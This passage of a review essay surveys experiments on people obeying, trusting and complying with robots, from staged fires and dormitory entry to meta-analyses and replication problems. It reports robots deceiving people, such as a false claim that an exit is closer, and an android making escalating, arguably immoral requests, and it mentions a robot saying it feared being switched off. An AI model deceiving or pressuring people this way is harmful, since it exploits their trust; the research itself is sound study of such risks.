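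The design also allows another explanation, because a human scientist introduced Pepper and ran the session when it was a helper, whereas participants dealt with no human when it was the experimenter. The helper may have been more persuasive because a scientist had vouched for it, rather than because it behaved like a peer. To separate these explanations, a scientist would have to introduce both versions of the robot in person, describing one as an assistant and the other as the participant's supervisor.

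This result is compatible with the high obedience in other experiments because the experiments measured different things. In the file task, people could think the robot's orders were ridiculous and still carry them out. Saunderson and Nejat's participants had to decide whose answer was more likely to be right, and calling a robot a supervisor doesn't show that it has a good memory. Giving orders can therefore help a robot keep someone working while making its advice less convincing.

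The obedience experiments mostly compared a robot with a human, whereas the Pepper experiment compared the same robot as an authority and as a peer. A robot could be less persuasive as an authority than as a peer and still influence most people. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that most people with the authoritative Pepper had changed their answers to follow its hints by the end, and that every participant finished the study. The peer role seems better for a robot meant to encourage patients to take medicine, but an experiment with 32 people on memory tasks is weak evidence for that.

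### An order to undo another robot's work

Obedience can also depend on who an order would harm. Wright, Dang and Sebo (2025) had 50 people build a series of towers with a partner robot while a second robot acted as manager. During the task, the manager told them to do something that undermined the partner's contribution. The two robots behaved as though they belonged to the same social group in one condition but not in the other.

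People were significantly less likely to obey the manager when the two robots had this bond, although they thought better of both robots. One explanation is loyalty to the partner, whose work the manager had told them to undo. Another is that the order seemed out of character for a manager on good terms with the partner, so people took it for a mistake.

Either way, the participants took account of relationships between machines rather than obeying automatically, although the only thing at stake was a robot's contribution to some towers. In the shock experiment, nearly everyone obeyed even though the supposed victim was a person. This difference doesn't show that people care more about robots than about humans, because Wright's participants had worked alongside the robot whose contribution was at stake, while the learner in the shock experiment sat out of sight in another room.

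### Whose authority people were obeying

The main objection to all these experiments is that participants may have been obeying the scientists rather than the robots. In *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, Chang, Rea and colleagues argue that the robots in earlier work got their authority from humans, because a researcher had to introduce them as experimenters or coaches. Their clearest example is an android built to look like a famous professor. It got people to do questionable things such as shredding documents, but only because they knew of the professor's achievements.

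Some of what participants said supports the objection. According to the passages that IEEE Spectrum quotes, Cormier's team found that people might shift authority from the robot to a person, and might assume the robot was malfunctioning when it asked for something unusual. Someone who thinks a robot is broken has no reason to respect its orders, so a participant who thought this and continued anyway was probably trying to satisfy the researchers.

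Obedience was much the same for a humanoid, a disc and a box with lights in Manitoba, and for robots as different as Baxter and a Roomba in Haring's experiments. If a robot's authority came from its appearance, such large differences in design should probably have had some effect. The authority may instead have come from the setting, since all these machines were in a laboratory where a researcher had put them in charge. However, they also used similar prods, so the words may have mattered more than either the robot or the researcher.

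Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the objection. In Manitoba, the researchers had told participants that they could leave and that it was "up to you how much data you give us", so those who carried on for the robot did more than the researchers had explicitly asked. Participants could still have taken the remark about data as a hint, since people often guess what a researcher really wants. But many also argued with the robot about stopping, which would make little sense if they thought it had no say in the matter, unless they hoped a researcher was listening.

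Haring's experiments give stronger evidence that the experimenter's authority is not the only thing that matters. People practised more than twice as long for the human coach as for the robots, although the same experimenter's authority backed them all and they all used the same script. Similarly, in Wright's experiment, the researchers put the manager robot in charge of both groups, but compliance varied with the relationship between the two robots.

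Much of a robot's authority therefore does come from whoever put it in charge, as the objection holds, but the robot itself still matters. Similarly, people obey a messenger partly because of who sent them, but may take the message less seriously if the messenger seems confused or unqualified. Haring and colleagues suggest that the coaches' unhelpful feedback weakened the robots' delegated authority, while ordinary social norms may have kept the human coach from losing authority in the same way.

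Chang and colleagues tried to create a robot that would need no introduction by an authority figure. They first interviewed 11 researchers about how they stop participants from noticing a hidden operator. The researchers said they restricted the robot's conversation, kept its delays short and regular, made its movements consistent and limited what it seemed to perceive. Chang's team then did the opposite with a Pepper robot, which conversed freely, paused for unpredictable lengths of time, moved at varying speeds and seemed to know what people were doing without looking at them.

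In an online experiment by Chang and colleagues, 942 people watched videos of a Pepper robot that gave them instructions. They complied with more requests when the robot behaved in ways that researchers avoid because such behaviour makes people suspect a hidden operator. Because they also rated the robot's authority lower when it behaved this way, the result is compliance and not obedience by the usual definition. The robot could still have borrowed authority from a person, as participants may have complied more because they thought that someone was controlling it. Chang and colleagues had expected such a suspicion to increase compliance.

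## Staged emergencies, robot guards and strangers' requests

Most participants in the obedience experiments had agreed to do a task, and the robot told them to carry on with it. In other studies, a robot asked people to do something unexpected, such as leave a smoky building by an unfamiliar exit, throw away a book or open a locked door. Researchers have often interpreted compliance with such requests as trust, or even overtrust, which means relying on a machine more than its performance warrants.

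### A guide robot in a smoke-filled building

The best-known experiment on overtrust took place at the Georgia Institute of Technology, where Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the 42 volunteers were mostly college students and did not know what the study was about. The researchers asked each of them to follow a robot to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which was brightly coloured and had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. In some sessions, it went into the wrong room first and travelled in a circle twice.

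In the conference room, the volunteers closed the door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot through the smoke, lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building rather than the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

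*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier by taking a detour. Robinette's team had expected that half to ignore the robot. A group of 26 is too small to establish that nearly everyone would follow such a robot, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that one obvious mistake destroys people's willingness to rely on it.

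The team then tried worse failures on the other 16 volunteers. For several of them, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. For others, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the way. Even then, most people did not go back the way they had come in.

In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette reported that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. Since all 26 in the main experiment followed, 11 of the 16 in the extra runs must have too. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) gives a count that differs by one person. The extra runs were too small to show which kind of failure most discourages people from following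 the robot, but the volunteers questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

### Simulations in which one mistake was enough

The same researchers had found nearly the opposite in computer simulations. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people recruited online had to find their way out of two virtual mazes and chose before each one whether to use a robot guide. Some robots went straight to the exit, some took a long way round, and others led people to a corner and stopped. Self-reported trust was 53% lower after poor guidance, and people's decisions to use the robot closely matched the trust they reported.

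How the researchers described the stakes affected how many people kept using the robot after a bad first round. In one version, people earned up to a dollar for getting out quickly. In the other, they had to imagine an emergency that they would survive only if they found the exit in time. Use of the robot fell by 50% in the emergency version and 30% in the bonus version. Many people who were playing for money said they no longer trusted the robot but used it again because they thought a poor guide was better than none.

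The researchers had to choose the robot's mistakes carefully because pilot participants overlooked some of them. When a virtual robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Others did not understand that a robot repeatedly bumping into a wall had failed. The finding that one mistake is enough therefore applies only to mistakes that people recognise.

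A later simulation was much closer to the staged fire. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner had a virtual robot lead people to a meeting room, directly or through another room. A message then announced a fire and gave people 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away. In the emergency, 71% of the people it had led directly followed the robot, compared with 24% of those it had taken on the detour.

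More people followed a robot that had already guided them badly if it apologized or promised to do better during the fire. Neither an apology nor a promise had a significant effect if the robot gave it on arrival at the meeting room. The claim "This exit is closer" also increased the number of followers, although the two exits were about equally far away. In Danaher's terms, this false claim is external state deception, and nobody tried to check it.

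A robot's explanations can also outweigh the example of other people. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) simulated an evacuation in which the robot pointed one way and a crowd of animated characters went another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions. Explanations are often recommended to make machines easier to understand, but they could lead more people the wrong way when the robot is mistaken.

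### Why people followed in the smoke

The volunteers may have thought that a robot could be bad at finding a meeting room but good at evacuations. That would explain their behavior in the staged fire, but not why most people in the office simulation stopped following the robot after seeing the same kind of detour.

Another possibility is that the volunteers didn't think they were in danger. Several dismissed the risk as part of the experiment, and others said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel an immediate threat. If so, they would have seen no risk in following the robot. People at a computer were even safer, but they were told that they had to escape quickly to survive, and they saw a countdown. They could lose this game, which gave them a reason to look for the best route.

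Wagner and colleagues also suggest that stress makes people passive in emergencies, so they focus on the most obvious way out and accept whatever directions they get. This explanation can't apply to volunteers who felt safe, but both explanations could be correct for different people. The experiment did not measure stress in a way that would tell the two explanations apart.

The most convincing explanation for the difference between the two experiments is that many volunteers in the staged fire never weighed the robot against the exit sign. In the survey afterward, many said they hadn't noticed the sign and had concentrated almost entirely on the robot. The sign was much harder to overlook in the office simulation, where it was in plain view and the instructions said that people could take any path they wished. This explanation doesn't assume that real smoke makes people trust machines.

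It doesn't explain everything, because the volunteers had walked in through the marked doorway and could have gone back to it even if they missed the sign. The researchers suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure, which its label would have encouraged. But they didn't test whether people would have followed a human guide or an illuminated arrow just as readily, so the experiment shows that people will follow a bad guide, but not that they do so because it is a robot.

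Repeating the experiment with these comparisons would be difficult. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes physical evacuation experiments as daunting, partly because the emergency has to seem real, and notes that many factors remain unexplored. The original result has still influenced robot design. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust as one reason for robots to keep out of people's way during an evacuation instead of guiding them.

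### Odd requests and a robot guard

Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) tested a request that, unlike an instruction to follow a guide out of a smoky building, had no obvious purpose. Their robot told people to throw books in the bin. Wagner and colleagues report that people were willing to do this when the robot was in the room, but not when it gave the instruction over a video link from another room. Physical presence had a weaker effect in the same direction in Haring's radar-image experiment.

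Maha Salem and colleagues (2015) tested whether people would refuse an unusual request from a robot that had already made errors. The errors did not stop them from complying. The staged fire had a similar result, but this study involved no smoke or time pressure, so stress can't be the only reason people do what a faulty robot asks.

Wagner and colleagues conclude from these experiments and their own that people tend to comply with robots because they believe the robot knows more than they do. That is plausible for an evacuation, but it explains less well why people threw away books when a robot asked them to, since the robot needed no special knowledge to make that request. People may instead have assumed that the books were part of the experiment and that nobody would mind.

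In a field experiment by Agrawal and Williams, a PR2 robot guarded a building's exit and told people to go another way. It moved its arms and torso and changed its tone of voice to seem authoritative. Chang and colleagues describe what appears to be the same robot as following people closely, speaking in a low, domineering voice and opening its arms to block their path. About 60% of people obeyed, although nobody had told them the robot had any right to give orders.

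People who obeyed the robot rated it as less aggressive than people who refused did. They may have obeyed because they trusted the robot, not because it intimidated them. The ratings could also reflect how people preferred to remember the robot after deciding whether to obey, since seeing it as reasonable or aggressive would help justify their choice. Randomly assigning people to a gentle or an aggressive guard would show whether aggression itself makes them less likely to obey.

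People do not comply with every robot that approaches them. Chang and colleagues mention that people ignored a robot that asked them to keep a safe distance from one another, and that children abused other robots even as the robots spoke to them. These failures prompted their online experiment on what they call authoritative presence, in which people complied more with a robot that seemed to have less authority. A robot in a public place may therefore need something other than apparent authority to get people's attention and cooperation.

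### A tall and a short robot with a questionnaire

Being small may help a robot get people to do what it asks. Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, tested this with a robot that looked like a serving table on wheels and never spoke. Forty-four students each did a short computer task. A researcher then told them the experiment was over and went to fetch their course credits. While they waited, the robot rolled in with a tablet displaying an invitation to answer 300 more questions voluntarily. They could stop after every 25.

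Half the students met a 95 cm version of the robot, and the other half met a 132 cm version. Similar numbers picked up the tablet, 17 of 22 with the short robot and 15 of 22 with the tall one. But students with the short robot answered more questions, an average of 132.9 compared with 80.6, and reported less discomfort.

Faber and colleagues point out that the reverse happens between people, who tend to comply more with someone tall. They suggest that compliance with a robot depends less on power than on whether it seems pleasant or cute. This is consistent with Saunderson and Nejat's finding that Pepper was more persuasive as a helper than as an authority.

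However, the evidence that height had an effect is weak. The difference was at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), and in a group of 22 it amounts to about four completed questionnaires, so a few unusually patient students could have produced it. In interviews, students did not mention the robot's height as a reason for complying. Some said they wanted to help, and one was curious about a robot with a tablet and thought "why not".

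### Robots that ask for entry or information

People's helpfulness and curiosity could be dangerous if someone uses a robot to get into a building or obtain information, though they do little harm when a robot asks people to fill in a questionnaire. In Booth and colleagues' experiment at a locked student dormitory, groups of passers-by let the robot in about 70% of the time, and individuals did so about 80% of the time in one version of the experiment.

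Fifteen people thought the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. They can hardly have trusted it in the ordinary sense. Perhaps they thought a bomb was very unlikely, or felt awkward about refusing. Making people more aware of the danger might not keep such a robot out, because these people had already thought of it.

Alexander Aroyo and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment with an android double of a famous professor. The android made 14 requests that became increasingly hard to justify, and repeated them more insistently if people did not respond. Participants complied even with requests they considered immoral. One was to retrieve a USB key from a hidden box, which in an office could mean handing over confidential files.

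The android influenced people through a real person's reputation, whereas the robot at the dormitory was a stranger to them. Checking who sent a robot would help against one that falsely claims to represent someone important. It would help less with people who hold the door for any robot because refusing seems rude.

### Cheating while a robot watches

A robot guard may also be meant to discourage dishonesty without giving orders. In *Cheating with robots*, Petisca, Esteves and Paiva tested this with 72 people and a virtual die. Before each of 20 throws, participants silently guessed whether the top or the bottom face would show the higher number. They reported their guess only after seeing the result, so they could lie without being caught to reach a score high enough to win €5.

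Some participants were alone, some sat beside a robotic head that watched them in silence, and others faced the same head while it watched and gave instructions. The average success rates were 59% alone, 53% with the silent robot and 58% with the talking one. Petisca and colleagues expected honest guessing to produce a rate of 50%, and the rates were significantly higher than that for participants who were alone or with the talking robot, but not for those with the silent one.

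They interpret this as evidence that the silent robot inhibited cheating. But the three groups did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that people cheated less in front of the silent robot than when they were alone. The average difference was only about one throw in 20.

The expected rate of 50% is also doubtful, because the die followed a fixed sequence in which the bottom face was higher in 12 of the 20 throws. An honest person who always chose the bottom would have scored 60%. A preference for the bottom face, or a suspicion that it was higher more often, would therefore look like cheating.

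Earlier studies do not settle whether a watching robot keeps people honest. Petisca and colleagues report that participants in a 2015 study by Guy Hoffman and colleagues cheated more when alone than when with a researcher or a robot that looked around at random. In a field study by Jodi Forlizzi and colleagues (2016), people stole more snacks from a table that was unattended or watched by a robot than from one watched by a person. Chang and colleagues, describing what seems to be the same study, say the robot did discourage people from taking food, though less than a person who sat there quietly.

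People can apparently feel watched by a robot without fearing it will catch them. Petisca's participants felt about equally watched with either robot, and much more watched than those who were alone. The researchers suggest that the talking robot's limited script revealed how little it could do, while people couldn't tell what the silent one could do. If they are right, a robot guard works best when people overestimate it, and concealing its limits would be a form of superficial state deception.

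### Complying without trusting

Whether these experiments show trust depends on how trust is defined. Wagner and colleagues define it as a belief that someone else will act in a way that reduces one's risk, in a situation where one has chosen to accept that risk. By their conditions, the result of relying on the robot must depend on what the robot does. The person must also have another option whose result doesn't depend on the robot, and that result must be better than being let down by the robot but worse than being well served by it. The person must also think it sufficiently likely that the robot will do its part.

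Suppose the marked exit takes one minute to reach, and the robot's exit takes half a minute if the robot is right and five minutes if it is wrong. Someone who knows this and follows the robot is trusting it. But a person who hasn't noticed the marked exit isn't passing it up by following the robot, and so isn't choosing to rely on the robot in this sense. Throwing away a laboratory's book when a robot asks doesn't meet the conditions for trust either, because the person probably has nothing at stake.

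After the staged fire, 81% of the volunteers agreed that following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this answer afterwards from their own actions. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, also object that asking about trust may have prompted people to give it as their reason. They instead asked people why they would comply, without mentioning trust.

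The study used three imaginary situations: a robot asks someone to follow it to an assembly point during a fire alarm, asks for a driving licence or other identification, or asks someone to unplug the internet cable of a cleaning robot that has supposedly malfunctioned. One group of 46 people watched videos of a small wheeled robot or a larger, partly humanlike one. A separate group of 50 answered questions online, first about the request alone and then about the same request from a robot sent by a specialist, such as a fire marshal. The table shows the share who said they would comply.

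| Request | Video, small robot | Video, humanlike robot | Online, no sender named | Online, sent by a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow in a fire | 79% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| Hand over identification | 38% | 25% | 26% | 38% |
| Unplug the cable | 88% | 66% | 32% | 44% |

Nearly everyone said they would follow the robot in a fire, many of them because they saw no alternative. One person wrote, "my only option is to follow". Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that people in the staged fire may have felt the same. They consider the request for identification the best test of trust, because people clearly have something to lose and can easily refuse. Most said they would refuse, which suggests people are more careful with robots than the staged fire implies.

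People also complied because they assumed the robot had permission to make its request. Some invented a job for it, such as checking whether visitors were supposed to be in the office. Others relied on robots they remembered from films, and one was ready to listen because the robot resembled the intelligent little machines in *Star Wars*. People who comply for these reasons may be trusting a fictional character, or whoever they imagine is in charge, more than the robot itself.

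Politeness is harder to identify as a motive. Participants said they would respond better to a friendly voice than a harsh one, but preferring a polite robot doesn't show that they obey because refusing would be rude. The clearest evidence of curiosity comes from the students who answered Faber's questionnaire. Researchers could separate these motives by varying the situation. For example, people who comply out of politeness should refuse more often if they can walk past without speaking, and those who comply out of curiosity should lose interest after meeting the robot several times.

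The answers Weerawardhana and colleagues collected are only predictions of what people would do, and they varied widely with how the researchers presented the request. Most people who watched the videos said they would unplug the cable, but only about a third of the online group did. The two groups came from different populations, so the videos may not fully explain the difference.

Saying who had sent the robot increased people's intention to comply with all three requests, though only slightly for the fire, where almost everyone had already agreed. The same people answered both versions, so they may have guessed that the extra information was meant to reassure them. At least one became more suspicious because the information reminded them that "the robot could be lying".

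## How reliable the evidence is

The result of a single experiment can depend heavily on details such as how the researchers present a robot's request. So researchers also pool the results of many studies, hoping that the effects of such details will cancel out.

### What pooled studies add

Research on robot deception is still too thin and varied to pool. Esposito and colleagues screened 291 records and included 16 studies, with 2,663 participants by their count. One survey supplied 1,565 of them (59%), while half the studies had fewer than 50 each. Some studies measured trust and others engagement, attachment, blame or mental workload, so the reviewers decided against a meta-analysis.

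The review summarises its findings in a table of arrows showing whether each type of deception raised or lowered each outcome. Each arrow is based on at most three studies. The arrows show only direction, so a loss of trust among 14 people looks the same as one among several hundred. The review covers only English-language publications that explicitly call the robot's behaviour deceptive, and it does not include Horstmann's study, in which a robot said it was scared of being switched off.

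Some results in the review support one another. Players in Dragan's study trusted a robot arm less after it feinted. In a 2021 study by Ali Ayub and colleagues, 60 people also lost trust in a robot that used misleading movements, although they found it more entertaining and intelligent.

Many more studies compare a robot in the room with the same robot on a screen or in virtual reality. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) covers 34 of them. It reports the results as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. By convention, an effect of 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large, whatever the sign. Negative values here appear to favour the robot in the room.

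| Outcome | Effects pooled | Participants | Average *r* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the robot as humanlike | 11 | 642 | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.15 |
| Feeling that it is a real social partner | 9 | 376 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 |
| Engagement | 9 | 402 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 |

None of these averages differs significantly from zero, and Esterwood and colleagues conclude that researchers can substitute robots on screens for physical ones. The results don't fully support this conclusion, because the interval for engagement includes both zero and 0.41, which is a more than medium-sized effect. The studies' results also varied by more than chance would explain, so a robot's physical presence may matter only in some situations.

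Esterwood and colleagues say their findings contradict an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues, in which physical robots did better on objective measures, though not in people's ratings. But their estimate for objectively measured engagement is too imprecise to contradict much, since it is based on only five effects and has an interval from −0.61 to 0.26.

None of the three outcomes was obedience or persuasion, so the evidence that people comply more with a robot that is in the room still comes from single experiments, such as Haring's comparison of live and video coaches and Bainbridge's study of people who threw away books.

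*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) pooled 943 effects from 327 studies to compare how customers respond to human employees and to robots, chatbots and algorithms in jobs that either could do. Customers responded somewhat less favourably to robots than to humans, with an average *r* of −0.17. The gap was largest in ratings of how humanlike (−0.64) and warm (−0.38) the robot seemed, and smaller in ratings of its competence (−0.20).

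The three averages for behaviour, such as choosing the robot's service or buying from the company, were all about −0.08 and not statistically significant. Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers have reservations about machines but choose and buy from them much as they would from people. This conclusion is weakly supported for robots, because the averages rest on three, 11 and two effects. The standard error for the group of 11 gives an interval of roughly −0.17 to 0.02, so the true effect could be as large as the robots' average disadvantage across all outcomes, and beyond the −0.1 that Gelbrich and colleagues treat as the limit of equivalence. Only about 30% of all the studies involved real interactions, and the rest used imagined scenarios.

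The meta-analysis has no separate result for compliance, but the results of the obedience experiments can be converted to the same scale. If the groups were of equal size, the 40-point gap between the man and the Nao in Manitoba corresponds to an *r* of about −0.42, and the 12-point gap in Maj's experiment to about −0.13. Both effects are larger than the average effect on customers' behaviour. This makes sense because a customer who wants coffee gets it whoever serves it, while someone renaming thousands of files has little reason to continue except the supervisor's instructions.

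Robots that looked more human did better with customers, relative to human staff, but a robot's form made no difference to obedience in the Manitoba research. Most of the customer studies measured opinions or intentions, which a pleasant appearance may influence more easily than whether people keep doing dull work for an hour.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) examined whether social cues, such as gaze, gestures and a human voice, make people trust a robot more. Across 44 effects and 4,147 participants, the average *r* was small, between 0.14 and 0.17. It is a range because the original papers described nine of the results only as non-significant, without a number. Counting these as zero gives 0.14, and leaving them out gives 0.17. For movement cues, four of the eight results had no number, so the average is 0.20 if they are counted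 as zero and 0.31 if they are left out.

Xu, Chen and You found that social cues had a stronger effect on trust in studies with a physically present robot. This is compatible with the results of Esterwood and colleagues, because they compared two forms of the same robot within each study, whereas Xu, Chen and You compared different studies, which may have differed in other ways too. Xu, Chen and You included chatbots and virtual assistants, and their search ended in May 2020, before researchers began connecting robots to today's language models. They left out studies that measured trust through behaviour, so their averages describe how far people say they trust a machine, and people may say this without following its advice.

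### What groups of 20 and 26 can establish

No meta-analysis covers the obedience experiments, so their reliability depends largely on the size of each one. In the shock experiment by Grzyb and colleagues, 18 of 20 people obeyed the robot and 18 of 20 obeyed the professor. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. The Wilson interval works well for small groups. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, then

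centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

margin = *z* ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

Here *p* is 0.9, *n* is 20 and *z*² is about 3.84, which gives

centre = (0.9 + 0.096) ÷ 1.192 = 0.836

margin = 1.96 ÷ 1.192 × √(0.0045 + 0.0024) = 0.137

The interval runs from 0.836 − 0.137 to 0.836 + 0.137, or from about 70% to 97%.

The professor's group has the same interval. A standard method estimates how far apart the two true rates could be by combining the distance from 90% down to one group's lower limit (20.1 points) with the distance from 90% up to the other's upper limit (7.2 points). The square root of 20.1² + 7.2² is about 21, so the identical scores are compatible with the robot being up to about 21 points more or less effective than the professor.

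That range easily includes the 12-point gap from Maj's file task. A study would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

Some of the same researchers ran an earlier Polish version of Milgram's experiment with human experimenters. Three times as many people refused to continue when the learner was a woman. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers wrote that their sample was too small for strong conclusions.

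When everyone in a group does the same thing, as in Robinette's staged fire, an exact limit is easy to calculate. If the true share of people who would follow the robot is *q*, the chance that all 26 follow it is *q* multiplied by itself 26 times, or *q*²⁶. The lower limit of the 95% interval is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

*q*²⁶ = 0.025, so *q* = 0.025^(1/26) = 0.868

So if only about 87% of such people would follow the robot, all 26 volunteers would still follow it in about one experiment in 40. Chance is clearly not the main problem with this result. The calculation treats the volunteers as a random sample of the people it is meant to describe, but they were mostly students in one university building, so it can't be used to predict how older guests would behave in a burning hotel.

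### Threats that larger groups would not remove

Novelty could affect almost any experiment in which people meet a robot for the first time, but not always in the same direction. Curiosity may have increased compliance with the robot that brought students a questionnaire, and made people less likely to switch off Horstmann's robot. In obedience experiments, unfamiliarity may instead have weakened the robot's authority. Gelbrich and colleagues found that chatbots and algorithms compared better with human staff in more recent studies than in earlier ones, but robots did not. They suggest that their data on robots, which begin in 2016, may cover too short a period to show improvement, and that customers may still be unfamiliar with robots.

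Single sessions are a bigger problem for studies of persuasion and trust repair, because those effects are meant to last. Even within six rounds, Dragan's most effective feint became much less effective. If the experiment had stopped after the first round, its results would have supported the wrong tactic for a robot that people meet repeatedly.

Student samples are common, and Esposito and colleagues warn that university settings may favour people who are used to technology. In the meta-analysis by Xu, Chen and You, social cues had a smaller effect on trust in university samples than in others, so studies of students may understate how much a friendly robot affects the public. Students may also be unusually willing to do as researchers ask, which would make obedience look more common than it is. These biases could work in opposite directions, so no single adjustment would correct for both.

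Hidden operators matter most in experiments where the robot had to respond flexibly, such as the Manitoba file task, the staged fire and Yasuda's games of rock-paper-scissors. An operator makes the robot seem more capable than it is, and one who knows what the experiment is supposed to find may unintentionally treat the groups slightly differently. Haring's coaches avoided this problem because they were programmed.

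Demand characteristics are a particular threat to experiments on obedience and odd requests. They are least likely to explain the results of field experiments in which people didn't know they were being studied. In such experiments, most passers-by let a robot into a locked dormitory, and about 60% of people obeyed a robot guarding an exit. Wanting to please a researcher therefore can't be the only reason people comply with robots, although some people may have guessed that a robot on its own was part of an experiment.

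Trust in the university's safety rules affects a narrower set of results. It could have made people more willing to give shocks, follow a robot through smoke or retrieve a USB key for an android. It hardly matters for renaming files, which is safe. Researchers could check its influence by asking participants afterwards how sure they were that the danger was real, then comparing how those who believed it and those who didn't had behaved. The answers wouldn't be fully reliable, since people who had just given someone shocks would have a motive to say they never thought the shocks were real.

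Selective publication occurs when researchers or journals leave null results unpublished. It distorts the evidence most in fields with small studies, because a difference between small groups must be large to be statistically significant. With 22 people in each of two groups, as in Faber's comparison of a tall and a short robot, the averages must differ by about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 0.3, every significant result would overstate it at least twofold. The results for robot height, robot gender and Pepper as an authority figure may all be exaggerated in this way.

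Gelbrich and colleagues, and Xu, Chen and You, both checked for selective publication and found no sign that it had seriously distorted their averages. Their checks don't cover the obedience experiments, which are too few for such methods to work well. The nine results without numbers also show that a null result can be published and still be unavailable to later researchers.

### Attempts to repeat the experiments

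*Crisis Ahead?* points out that large projects in several behavioural sciences have failed to reproduce many published effects, and asks whether studies of people with robots have the same problem. They may, because robot researchers often borrow methods from psychology, and one team failed several times to reproduce established findings on social facilitation, the effect of other people's presence on performance. Heyselaar's failure to reproduce the politeness study raises similar doubts about the theory that people treat computers as social actors.

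Researchers in human-robot interaction began to address replication fairly recently. According to *Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction*, the field's main conference introduced a theme in 2020 for papers that repeat earlier work. In 2021, Daniel Ullman, Salomi Aladia and Bertram Malle used a case study on trust in robots to discuss the challenges of replication. *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research*, a 2024 IEEE RO-MAN workshop that sought to organise replications across several laboratories, described the size of the problem as "yet unknown".

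Repeating a robot experiment is harder than repeating a questionnaire, because another laboratory needs the same robot, software and timing, but it can be done. *Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) describes a fairly complex experiment that a research assistant with no experience in robotics ran in two laboratories in different parts of the world. Other experiments may be harder to transfer, and one that does transfer may still produce different results. Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues, in *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*, propose a standard appendix for the details that papers often leave out for lack of space. The appendix would also help with meta-analysis, since it could preserve numbers like the nine that Xu, Chen and You were missing.

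Some studies of deception and obedience have come close to replicating earlier ones. Maj's file task reproduced the direction of the Manitoba result but not its size. Haring's results for civilians and cadets match closely, although the same team ran both experiments. Two teams found no significant conformity to robots among adults making easy judgments about lines. But Robinette's own office simulation did not reproduce the most surprising result of the staged fire, that people were willing to follow a guide that had already made a mistake.

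### Which findings have the best support

The table ranks the main findings from most to least secure. Findings rank highest if separate teams have obtained them by comparing people's actual behaviour, and lower if they come from a single experiment, however large the effect. The staged fire and the electric shocks are among the most dramatic experiments on robots, but they rank below the renaming of computer files because less evidence supports what people usually conclude from them.

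| Finding | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many people do what a robot tells or asks them to do | Strong | Several teams found this in laboratories and public places, though it is unclear whose authority people were following |
| People obey robots less than humans in tedious tasks | Strong for the direction, weak for the size | Three teams found a gap, but it ranged from 12 to 40 points in the file task alone |
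| People trust a robot less once they recognise that it has deceived them | Strong | Games, videos and a driving simulation agree, but few studies compare a lie with an honest mistake |
| Cheating to win makes a robot seem more intentional | Fairly good | Several experiments agree, mostly from one group using one game |
| Adults follow groups of robots on ambiguous questions but not on easy ones | Moderate | The studies are small, and one found no significant effect with ambiguous items |
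| People follow a guide robot after seeing it make a mistake | Mixed | Everyone did in the staged fire, but most people did not in a similar simulation |
| Children follow robots' wrong answers on easy questions | Tentative | One experiment with 43 children |
| Robots persuade better as peers than as authorities | Tentative | One experiment with 32 people, in which the peer also had a scientist's introduction |
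| People give shocks as readily for a robot as for a professor | Tentative | One experiment with 40 people, compatible with a gap of 21 points either way |
| A body makes a language model more persuasive | Untested | No experiment has had the same model argue the same case with and without a robot |

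## Manipulation by robots in everyday use

The researchers seldom gained anything from what participants did in these experiments, and they usually explained any deception soon afterwards. A company that sells a talking robot may profit from its influence for years, and no one tells its customers about any deception.

### When influence becomes manipulation

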